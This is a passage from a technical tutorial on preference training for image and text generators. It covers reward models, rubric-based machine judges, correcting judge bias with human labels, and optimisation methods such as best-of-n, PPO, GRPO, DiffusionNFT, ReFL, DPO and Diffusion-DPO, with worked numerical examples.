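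Su and colleagues conclude that preference training reduces a model's ability to understand pictures. Part of the drop they report for HPSv3 may come from comparing different models, because they treat Qwen2.5-VL as its starting point, while Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL. Su and colleagues provide better evidence by training a smaller Qwen model on ImageReward's comparisons. Its scores on the caption tests fell even when they changed only a few layers or limited the size of the changes.

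Their solution was to add training pairs with one picture and two captions. Suppose that a score is the sum of the picture's general appeal, $a(y)$, and its match to the prompt, $m(x, y)$. For an ordinary pair, the loss depends on

$$a(y_w) - a(y_l) + m(x, y_w) - m(x, y_l)$$

and the model can make this large through appeal alone. If both sides have the same picture $y$ but different captions, $a(y)$ cancels, and only $m(x_w, y) - m(x_l, y)$ remains. Such pairs need no new human preferences, because existing datasets of questions about images already contain right and wrong answers. Su and colleagues converted 37,444 of these and mixed them with about 120,000 of ImageReward's comparisons.

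The resulting 2-billion-parameter model was 66.3% accurate on ImageReward's test pairs, slightly below HPSv3's 66.8%, but it was more useful for choosing among generated pictures. When the generator FLUX.1-Schnell drew 50 pictures for each prompt and the model picked the one it scored highest, 78.1% of the chosen pictures passed the GenEval tests of objects, colours, counts and positions, compared with 75.7% for the next-best reward model. GenEval measures exactly what the extra pairs train the model to judge, so the result doesn't show that the chosen pictures were better in other ways.

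### Machine judges and checklists

A developer can use a general-purpose model as the judge instead of training a reward model. The program can give the model an image, ask "Is this a good image of" followed by the prompt, and use the probability that the answer begins with "yes" as the score. This method needs no preference labels, but its scores don't necessarily match people's preferences. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was very good at telling captions apart, but it picked the image people preferred in only 56.6% of ImageReward's pairs.

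Machine judges also have biases. *Metric Match* (2026) lists biases towards answers in a particular position, longer answers, and the judge's own writing. Position bias is the easiest to deal with. Ban and colleagues had their judge compare every pair in both orders and counted half a win for each side when the verdict changed with the order.

A judge may do better with specific questions than with a general one. A *rubric* is a list of explicit criteria that a judge checks an output against. Ban and colleagues used a Gemini model to turn each of 10,000 prompts into a checklist of about 18 yes-or-no questions. One prompt is for a colouring-book page with a symmetrical mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Its 16 questions include whether there is a mandala, whether there are skulls, whether the skulls are tiny and whether they are part of the mandala.

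Some questions depend on others. If the picture has no skulls, the program marks the two further questions about skulls as failed without asking them. The reward is the share of questions answered "yes". A picture that lacks only the skulls fails three of the 16 questions and scores 0.81, while one that lacks only the mandala fails eight and scores 0.50. The dependencies give more weight to the main subject without anyone setting weights by hand.

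This checklist covers only what the prompt specifies, so a generator can satisfy it by crowding the picture with easily recognised objects. Another checklist therefore covers unwanted additions, but it applies only when the prompt requires strict adherence, because some additions are reasonable. An Impressionist country road, for example, may well have flowers beside it that the prompt didn't mention.

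Even with good questions, a checklist misses most of what makes a picture attractive. A generator trained only to satisfy the first checklist won 37% of comparisons with the original, so Ban and colleagues combined checklists with a preference model. They also note that no human checked the questions, so some may be wrong or ambiguous.

### Learning a rubric from preferences

A checklist written from the prompt reflects the prompt, not what raters turned out to prefer. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, learn general rules from human comparisons instead:

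1. A Gemini model looks at 256 pairs of pictures, explains why people preferred one of each pair, and turns its explanations into rules.
2. A smaller judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, gives every picture a score for every rule, which is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the picture satisfies the rule.
3. A regression finds the weights with which the rules best predict the human choices, and the program keeps the 20 rules with the largest positive weights.
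4. The Gemini model examines 16 pairs that the current rules rank wrongly and proposes new rules. The program then repeats the process from the second step, for ten rounds in all.

The regression minimises

$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j| + \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-\sum_j w_j \Delta_{ij}}\right)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of rule $j$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is its score for the preferred picture in pair $i$ minus its score for the other one. The second sum is the usual comparison loss. The first charges for every weight, so a rule that adds little ends up with a weight of exactly zero. Without that charge, 256 pairs would be too few to choose reliably among a large number of overlapping rules.

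Developers can read the rules this method learns. In one set learned from HPSv3's data, the heaviest rule, with a weight of 1.52, concerns realistic and sophisticated lighting. Another, with a weight of 0.76, is to "prioritize compositional impact and atmospheric depth over literal semantic accuracy". A rule against leaving out requested objects to make a scene more attractive has a weight of only 0.02. Su and colleagues found the same preference for looks over accuracy in trained reward models, but here developers can see it and change it.

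The rules can also be oddly specific. In a set learned from Pick-a-Pic with a larger judge, the two rules with the largest weights concern the brushed steel of a DeLorean car and the refraction of glass sculptures. The judge is instructed to answer "yes" when a rule mentions something that isn't in the prompt, so these rules should not affect how it judges most pictures. They probably reflect a few memorable training pairs.

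On MMRB2, a test of 1,000 expert comparisons that none of these models had trained on, Qwen3-VL-8B with the learned rules was 62.5% accurate, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. On HPSv3's own test pairs, HPSv3 scored 74.0% and Qwen3-VL-8B with the rules scored 63.9%. The rules therefore seem to transfer better to new kinds of pictures, though sampling error could explain part of a 3-point difference on 1,000 pairs.

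Kao and colleagues also report that the same judge without rules scored 26.5% on MMRB2 when it rated each picture separately, mostly because ties counted as errors. With half a point for each tie, it scored 58.0%. The rules mattered less for a stronger judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which was 70.8% accurate when it compared the two pictures without rules and 70.8% or 71.4% with them, depending on which data the rules came from. The rules still help this judge by letting it score pictures one at a time, which is more convenient for training.

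The figure of 256 pairs understates the human effort, because Kao and colleagues also used an existing reward model to help select the pairs and a separate set of comparisons to choose the best round. Still, the method needs far fewer labels than PickScore or HPSv3, and it can improve a generator. In one test, 30 students chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts. One picture came from the original generator, and the other three came from generators trained with an ordinary reward model, with simpler rules and with the learned rules. The students chose the picture from the generator trained with the learned rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

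### What machine labels cost

Using a rubric means paying for computing time instead of labels. Scoring each picture takes 20 calls to the judge, or about 20 times the computation of one score from a reward model of similar size. Training on 10,000 prompts with four pictures each takes 800,000 calls. At 4 to 38 cents per judgement, people could rate the same 40,000 pictures once each for $1,600 to $15,200, but they would take weeks. Training needs each batch of scores before it can produce the next batch of pictures, so it would have to wait for them.

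Machine labels were not always much cheaper than human ones. *JudgeLM* (2023) spent about 4,000 dollars on 100,000 judgements by GPT-4, or 4 cents each, the same as the lowest price for a human label. Lambert's more recent figure for a machine label is less than a cent.

### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Biased labels are a problem even when they are cheap. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most projects either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or apply informal fixes. The alternative is to measure the judge's errors on a small number of human-labelled outputs and allow for them.

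Suppose that a judge accepts 90% of good pictures but also 30% of bad ones. If a share $p$ of a generator's pictures is good, the judge will accept a share

$$q = 0.9\,p + 0.3\,(1 - p)$$

If the judge accepts 60%, then $p$ is 50%, so the raw verdicts overestimate $p$ by 10 percentage points. The two error rates are also estimates, and they are uncertain when the human sample is small. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty in a statistical test that keeps the chance of wrongly approving a model below a chosen limit. The error rates can also change when the generator does, since a judge that catches crude mistakes may miss subtle ones.

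*Prediction-powered inference* makes a similar correction without separate error rates. It takes the judge's average over a large number of outputs, $N$, and adds the average difference between human and judge on a small number, $n$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - f_j)$$

Here $f$ is the judge's verdict and $h$ is the human's, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. Suppose a judge approves 70% of 10,000 pictures. On a random 200 of them, people approve 58% and the judge approves 68%. The judge's rate is 10 points too high, so we estimate that people would approve 60% of all the pictures. The judge's bias doesn't distort this estimate, because the human labels measure the bias. The judge helps only to the extent that its verdicts correlate with the human ones. If the correlation is $\rho$, and the judge's verdicts are unlimited and have the best possible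 weight in the formula, a given precision takes $1 - \rho^2$ times as many human labels as it would without the judge.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a machine judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method that uses human labels to correct the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

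An example with yes-or-no questions shows why. Suppose that a model and its judge each answer 90% of the questions correctly, and the judge marks an answer wrong whenever it disagrees. In the best case, they never make a mistake on the same question. The judge then catches all of the model's errors, which are 10% of the answers, but it also marks another 10% wrong that are correct. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so the evaluation still needs 56% of the human labels. If the model and judge share any accuracy $a$ above one half, the fraction of human labels needed in this best case is $1/(2a)$, which never falls below one half.

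The formula for $\rho$ still applies to preferences between two pictures, where the only correct answer is what people choose. A judge that agrees with people on 71% of evenly balanced pairs, about the level of Gemini 3 Flash on MMRB2, has a correlation $\rho$ of roughly 0.42 with their choices. It would reduce the number of human comparisons needed to measure a win rate by only about 18%. A judge with 90% agreement would reduce it by 64%.

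## Changing the generator to raise the predicted rating

With a reward model, a developer can score millions of outputs and adjust the generator so that it earns higher scores. The usual objective for a prompt $x$ is the average predicted rating minus a KL penalty:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x, y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting from the reference model.

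### The optimum of the penalised objective

This objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta \log (P^*/P_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r$ in the objective leaves

$$J(\theta) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P^*)$$

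The first term does not depend on $\theta$, and the divergence is zero only when $P_\theta$ equals $P^*$. The best generator is therefore the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The table applies the formula to a prompt with only three possible summaries.

| | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C | Average reward | Divergence |
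|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

At $\beta = 1$ the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by them gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which the formula then divides by their sum, 2.15. Halving $\beta$ squares the multipliers, and C becomes the most likely summary. Further gains in reward also require more divergence. Going from the reference to $\beta = 1$ raises the average reward by 0.56 points and adds 0.30 nats of divergence (the unit when logarithms are natural), while halving $\beta$ raises the reward by another 0.52 points and adds another 0.76 nats.

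The formula only reweights outputs the reference model can already produce. An output with zero probability stays at zero, and a rare output needs a predicted rating $6.9\beta$ higher to become as likely as one that was a thousand times as common. Errors in the reward model are also exponentiated, so at $\beta = 0.5$, overrating an output by one point multiplies its probability relative to other outputs by 7.4.

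The same solution holds for pictures. Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026) state it for flow models in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, and point out that a high average reward can hide bad failures. A developer who mainly wants to avoid malformed pictures can instead maximise the average reward of, say, the worst 10%. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimum keeps its exponential form, but with a different reward, which is zero for every picture whose original reward is above a threshold and increasingly negative below it. The developer can find the threshold using only scored samples from the original generator, then use ordinary fine-tuning with the new reward.

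Computing $Z(x)$ for three summaries takes one line of arithmetic, but nobody can compute it over every possible text or picture, so practical methods have to approach the optimum indirectly.

### Best-of-n

The simplest method, best-of-$n$, leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The program samples $n$ outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. This works with any score and doesn't require access to the generator's weights.

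The method also has a known limit on its drift. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's outputs that score lower than a given output. Best-of-n keeps that output only if the other $n - 1$ draws all score lower, so it multiplies the output's probability by $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the outputs that best-of-n keeps. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ over those outputs,

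$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

with equality when no outputs tie. The limit is about 1.84 nats at $n = 16$ and 3.86 at $n = 128$. No output can become more than $n$ times as likely as before, so a strange picture that the generator draws once in a thousand attempts appears at most 16 times in a thousand under best-of-16, however much the reward model overrates it.

When the *ImageReward* model chose the best pictures from sets of 9, 25 or 64, people preferred its choices to random ones 77.1% of the time on average. Generating more outputs to choose from brings diminishing returns. The best of 16 outputs beats 94% of the reference model's outputs on average, and the best of 128 beats 99% but takes eight times the computation. In one dialogue experiment, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found no further improvement beyond 128 answers. The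 developer must also repeat this computation for every request, which is the main reason to change the generator's weights instead.

### Policy gradients for text

For language models, the classic method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Each round has four steps:

1. The generator writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts $\beta \log(P_\theta/P_{\mathrm{ref}})$, whose average is the KL penalty.
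3. A separate network, the *value model*, predicts how much reward to expect. The actual result minus this prediction is the *advantage*, $A$.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.

Generating text is slow, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. The generator changes with every update, and the old answers gradually stop being representative of what it writes. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho$ of each token's current probability to its probability when the generator wrote it, and maximises

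$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where clip limits $\rho$ to the given range. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%. This keeps one lucky answer from changing the generator too much.

PPO needs four models: the generator, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, lists this among PPO's drawbacks, along with instability and the need for new samples throughout training.

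Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value model. The generator produces several outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (*AdaGRPO*, 2026). For example, four pictures with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Comparing outputs within a prompt also stops easy prompts, on which every output scores well, from dominating training.

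### Denoising steps as decisions

A policy gradient needs the probability of what the generator did. For text, this is the product of the token probabilities. A diffusion model can reach the same picture by countless paths through noisy intermediate images. The picture's probability is a total over all these paths, which nobody can compute exactly.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the total by treating every denoising step as a separate decision. In a random sampler, the network computes an average next image $\mu_\theta$, and the program draws the actual next image from a Gaussian distribution around it. If $z_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$ and $\sigma_t$ is the size of the random part, the log-probability of one step is

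$$\log p_\theta(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x) = -\frac{\|z_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(z_t, x)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

DDPO is a policy gradient method that scores the finished picture and applies that one score to every step that led to it. The probability of each step is easy to differentiate. The HERO method described earlier updates its generator with a policy gradient of this kind.

DDPO works with scores that have no gradient. Black and colleagues used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make pictures with small files, large files, or high scores from an aesthetic predictor. With the same number of reward queries, DDPO produced higher rewards on all three tasks than training the generator to imitate its own pictures, weighted by reward.

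In another test, a vision-language model described each picture, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. The original generator never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", so if it had trained on that prompt alone, there would have been no success to reinforce. The pictures for this and similar prompts improved only because the generator trained on easier prompts at the same time. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although no prompt had specified this style. Black and colleagues suggest that this happened because cartoons of animals doing human things are common in the training data, or because the vision-language model recognises them more easily.

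Flow models create a further difficulty, because after the starting noise their sampler is deterministic and there are no random decisions to reinforce. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) solves this by replacing the sampler with a random one whose noisy images have the same distribution at every moment. A step of length $\Delta$ becomes

$$z_{t-\Delta} = z_t - \Delta\left(v_\theta + \frac{g_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon_\theta\right) + g_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;\xi$$

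where $v_\theta$ is the network's velocity, $\hat\epsilon_\theta = z_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$ is its estimate of the noise in the image, $\xi$ is fresh random noise and $g_t$ sets how much of it to add. Each step removes slightly more noise than before and then adds some back. Every step is now a draw from a Gaussian distribution, so GRPO applies.

Flow-GRPO also saves computation by using only 10 denoising steps per picture during training. The pictures are worse than usual, but GRPO only depends on which pictures in a group are better than the rest.

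### DiffusionNFT: good and bad pictures as training targets

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *DiffusionNFT* that these methods tie training to a slow, random sampler and require storing every intermediate image. Their alternative needs only finished images and their scores, so the generator can use any sampler.

DiffusionNFT turns each score into a number $q$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a picture that is average for its prompt. As in ordinary training, it then adds fresh noise to the finished picture, which determines a target velocity $v$ that would lead back to that picture. If $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the velocity from the version of the network that made the picture, the loss in its simplest setting is

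$$q\,\|v_\theta - v\|^2 + (1 - q)\,\|(2v_{\mathrm{old}} - v_\theta) - v\|^2$$

The first term draws the network towards the picture. The second draws the network's mirror image towards it, which pushes the network itself away. For a single picture, the loss is lowest at

$$v_\theta = v_{\mathrm{old}} + (2q - 1)(v - v_{\mathrm{old}})$$

An average picture, with $q = 0.5$, leaves the target unchanged. A picture with $q = 0.9$ moves the target 80% of the way towards itself, and one with $q = 0.1$ moves it the same distance away from itself.

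When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term, so that the generator learned only from good pictures, the rewards collapsed almost at once. They note that this differs from language models, where training only on good answers remains a strong baseline.

DiffusionNFT's loss has no KL penalty, so it does not train the generator towards $P^*$. It trains the generator to improve on a recent version of itself. After each round, the program replaces that version's weights with a weighted average of the old and new ones. Replacing them completely gave fast progress at first and then instability, while changing them very little made training slow.

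Both GRPO and DiffusionNFT need far more scores than people could supply. In each round, Zheng and colleagues generate 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 in total. At one round per training iteration, 1,000 iterations would require about 1.15 million scores, which would cost about $46,000 if people rated the pictures at 4 cents each.

### Passing the reward's gradient back through the picture

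Policy gradients treat the reward as a number from a black box. But most image reward models are neural networks, so backpropagation can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the score and trace that effect back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Each image therefore provides a detailed direction for improvement instead of a single number. This doesn't work directly for text, because choosing a token is a discrete step with no gradient.

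The obstacle is the length of the process. Tracing an effect through 40 denoising steps means storing the network's internal values for all of them, and the gradient can grow out of control on the way. Xu, Liu and colleagues dealt with this in a method called ReFL, which they introduced along with *ImageReward*. They had the network predict the finished picture at each of 40 steps and scored the predictions. Before step 15 all the scores were low, but after step 30 they mostly showed which pictures would turn out well. ReFL therefore works as follows:

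1. The program runs the sampler without storing anything until a randomly chosen step among the last ten.
2. It takes one step with gradients switched on and jumps from there to a prediction of the finished picture.
3. The reward model scores the prediction, and the gradient passes back through that one step to the weights.

Always choosing the final step made training very unstable. ReFL also alternates these updates with ordinary training on real pictures to keep the generator from overfitting to the reward model.

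*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) groups ReFL with DRaFT and AlignProp. DRaFT passes the gradient back through either the whole sampling process or only its last few steps, which saves memory but gives less control over the early steps. Zheng and colleagues argue that memory and unstable gradients in practice limit these methods to late steps. A picture's layout settles early, so late steps can improve texture and lighting but can hardly change where objects are.

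Generators that need only a few steps avoid much of the problem. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, trained a four-step generator by passing reward gradients through all four steps. Training used no pictures, although the network started from the weights of Stable Diffusion 3. They had found that the reward gradient was much larger than the imitation gradient in an existing method that combined rewards with imitation of a slower generator. This suggested that imitation was mainly a computationally demanding way to restrain the generator.

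To use less computation, Luo and colleagues restrain the generator in three other ways. They penalise the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones, vary the sampler's randomness during training, and maximise several reward models at once. With only one reward model, the pictures were still oversaturated. They assume that reward models all rate good pictures highly but make different mistakes, so a picture that scores well on all of them is probably good. That assumption fails for any mistake the reward models share, and many of them were trained on similar preference data. Exploiting such mistakes is called over-optimisation, and precise gradients make it easier.

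### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for $P^*$ and use it in reverse. Every reward has an optimal generator, so a generator also implies a reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{P^*(y \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is impossible to compute, but it is the same for every output to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. The chance that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ then depends only on probabilities that the two models can compute, and the developer can fit the generator directly to the raters' choices:

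$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The loss is the same as for a reward model, except that an output's score is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred summary and halved that of the other, the scores differ by $0.5 \log 4$, or 0.69. This corresponds to raters choosing the first summary two thirds of the time. In the three-summary example, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ makes C 3.43 times as probable as before and A 0.46 times as probable. The logarithms of those two factors differ by 2, as do the rewards.

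As with a reward model, a comparison has more influence when the current scores rank its two texts wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important. Without it, raising the probability of preferred texts and lowering that of rejected ones could make the model degenerate.

DPO removes the separate reward model and the generation of new outputs during training, but it still needs human labels. Every update uses a comparison that somebody made, and DPO cannot score an output that no one has compared. Rafailov and colleagues point out that PPO can also learn from unlabelled prompts, because its reward model rates the answers.

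In theory, the two methods have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model is right and the comparisons cover all the outputs that matter. With limited data, they can produce different generators. DPO's loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the two outputs of each pair, so both outputs can become less probable as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls further. The lost probability then goes to outputs outside the dataset, for which the labels provide no direct information.

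In early experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Both used the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. In 272 judgements, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. But PPO is hard to tune. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues couldn't get a publicly available PPO-trained model to do better than the model before fine-tuning. These 2023 results show that DPO was easier to use well, but not that the best results it can achieve are better than PPO's.

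### Diffusion-DPO: noise prediction in place of probability

DPO needs the probabilities of two finished outputs, which a diffusion model cannot provide. Diffusion-DPO therefore compares whole denoising paths instead of finished pictures. It then applies Jensen's inequality. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that this gives an upper bound on the loss, and that training can estimate the bound from one random step at a time. Finally, Diffusion-DPO replaces each step's log-probability with the ordinary training error, on the principle that a picture is probable under a model that can accurately remove noise from it.

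In practice, the program takes a labelled pair, adds noise to both pictures, and has the current model and the reference model predict that noise. If $e_\theta$ and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are their squared errors, the loss, which *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) writes out in full, has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(-k\,\big[(e_\theta(y_w) - e_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)) - (e_\theta(y_l) - e_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l))\big]\Big)$$

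where $k$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.10 on both pictures, and the current model's is 0.09 on the preferred one and 0.11 on the other. The bracket is then −0.02, and with $k = 50$ the model implies a 73% chance that the rater prefers the first picture. Training increases this chance by making the model better at denoising preferred pictures and worse at denoising rejected ones.

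D3PO, which updated a generator from people's choices between its own pictures, has a similar loss to Diffusion-DPO. According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), the two methods differ mainly in where they get the noisy images. D3PO takes them from the generator's own sampling path, while Diffusion-DPO adds fresh noise to a finished picture. Diffusion-DPO can therefore learn from any collection of compared pictures, including those made by other generators.

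The replacements also make the learning signal vague. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot with the number 42 on its chest. Raters may prefer one picture only because its number is legible, but Diffusion-DPO applies that preference equally to the background, pose and lighting, and to every denoising step.

ToPO concentrates each label on the places and steps where the two pictures differ most. To find them, it adds the same noise to both pictures and measures where the reference model's errors diverge. It then uses the model's links between words and image regions to give more weight to differences in what the prompt mentions. This requires no extra labels or reward model. With the same training budget, raters in a blind study preferred ToPO's pictures to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons, which suggests that Diffusion-DPO leaves some of the information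 in each comparison unused.

### Imitating good outputs or conditioning on the rating

A developer can also avoid both reinforcement learning and pairwise losses by returning to imitation. The generator produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and the generator trains on those above a threshold. A refinement keeps every output but weights it by $e^{r/\beta}$. For text, this has the right optimum in principle, because samples from the reference model with these weights follow $P^*$ exactly. But a low $\beta$ concentrates the weight on a few samples. In the three-summary example at $\beta = 0.5$, summary C makes up a tenth of the samples but carries two thirds of the weight. For diffusion models, Black and colleagues add that the training error only approximates a log-probability, so the theory no longer guarantees the result.

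Conditioning on the rating also learns by imitation, but it keeps the bad outputs. The developer writes each output's rating in front of it, trains the generator to reproduce the whole collection, and then asks for an output with a high rating. By Bayes' rule, an ideal model would produce

$$P(y \mid x, \text{high}) \propto P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{high} \mid x, y)$$

The chance of a high rating replaces the exponential. If summaries A, B and C have a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of a high rating, the probabilities of generating them change from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.34, 0.43 and 0.23.

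Conditioning is attractive because it changes the generator more gently. The penalised objective with a small $\beta$ favours whatever scores highest, whereas conditioning aims to reproduce the whole range of outputs that earn a good rating, which is useful when a person wants several different pictures to choose from. The divergence also cannot exceed $\log(1/s)$, where $s$ is the share of outputs with the requested rating, so requesting a rating that 5% of outputs earn limits the divergence to 3.0 nats. If the developer requests a rating that good outputs regularly get, the model is also less likely to produce strange outputs that earn extreme scores through the reward model's errors.

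A model conditioned on ratings has to learn what outputs look like at every rating, which is harder than learning to produce good ones, and the results are often worse. Asking for a rating above those of nearly all the training examples also brings back the risk of extreme outputs. The model cannot separate quality from biases the raters share. If raters like copied sentences, highly rated summaries will contain more of them.

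An old experiment in *ImageReward* gives some support to conditioning for images. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 in several ways with the same reward model, and people compared the resulting images with the original generator's on prompts from real users.

| Method | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|
| ReFL (reward gradients) | 58.8% |
| Real pictures, with "Weird image" in the captions of poor ones | 55.2% |
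| Repeated training on its own best pictures, one round | 49.9% |
| The same, three rounds | 21.0% |
| Training weighted by reward | 39.5% |

Marking poor pictures in the caption is a simple form of conditioning, and it was the only method besides ReFL that improved the generator. Training on good outputs alone did not help, and repeating it made the generator worse. This fits the collapse Zheng and colleagues later saw when they removed the negative part of DiffusionNFT. However, ReFL's designers ran the comparison, and other settings might have suited the other methods better.

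### Choosing among the methods

The methods differ most in what they require.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Any score | $n$ outputs for every request |
| PPO, DDPO, Flow-GRPO | Any score, and the probability of each token or step | New outputs throughout training |
| DiffusionNFT | Any score | New outputs throughout training |
| ReFL, DRaFT | A score with a gradient | Memory, weak control of early steps |
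| DPO, Diffusion-DPO | Comparisons | No information about outputs unlike those compared |
| Conditioning | Rated outputs | A harder prediction task |

In the clearest recent head-to-head comparison of online training methods for images, Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one reward at a time and found DiffusionNFT 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. On GenEval, DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 in more than 5,000. DiffusionNFT also started from a lower score because it doesn't use classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that runs the network both with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. The original generator scores 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it.

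These scores measure what the training rewarded, so they show which method optimises faster rather than which produces better pictures. Raising a score can also lower other qualities. Training with Flow-GRPO on PickScore raised that score from 22.3 to 23.5, but GenEval fell from 0.63 to 0.54. A version trained with DiffusionNFT on five rewards together reached 23.8 on PickScore and 0.94 on GenEval, which suggests that the choice of rewards matters at least as much as the optimiser.

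Human votes show that DiffusionNFT can improve a strong generator. Ban and colleagues used it to train FLUX.2-dev, and their best version was rated 69 points higher on Arena than the original. They did not test the same rewards with another optimiser.

Su and colleagues used their reward model for best-of-n selection and for training with DiffusionNFT. Compared with other reward models, it improved GenEval by an average of 4.0% in selection and 5.5% in training. The two gains have different baselines, so they don't show whether selection or training is better.

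The choice between best-of-n and training also depends on how many requests the generator will handle. Best-of-16 makes 15 extra pictures per request, so after about 77,000 requests it would have made as many extra pictures as the 1.15 million in the DiffusionNFT example. Training also uses compute to update the weights, but making the training pictures with fewer denoising steps saves some. For a small project, best-of-n probably takes less compute, and the developer can simply switch it off. A service with millions of users would quickly save more compute than the training used, and it could still apply best-of-n to the trained generator for the most important requests.

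## Getting more from each human label

A project can afford only so many human labels, but the developer can choose what the raters see. The developer can show them pairs whose comparison would correct the reward model, outputs for prompts from which the generator can learn more, and outputs from the current generator instead of the original one.

### Labelling the current generator's outputs

After offline collection, training moves the generator towards outputs that no rater has seen, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Online collection reduces this problem, and Ziegler and colleagues found that it helped with summaries but not with style. It also keeps the labels relevant to what the generator currently produces. For example, raters might mostly reject early summaries of the beach post that leave out the first date. Once every summary mentions the date, more comparisons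 of those early summaries add nothing, but comparing two current ones can show whether readers care more about the bicycle or his nerves.

Online collection still covers only what the generator writes. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, call this passive exploration and point out that it can miss rare good outputs. Suppose one output deserves a rating one point higher than all the others, which are equally good. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum of the penalised objective multiplies that output's probability relative to the others by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. If the reference model writes it only once in 22,000 draws, raters may never see it, even though it should make up half of the generator's outputs after optimisation.

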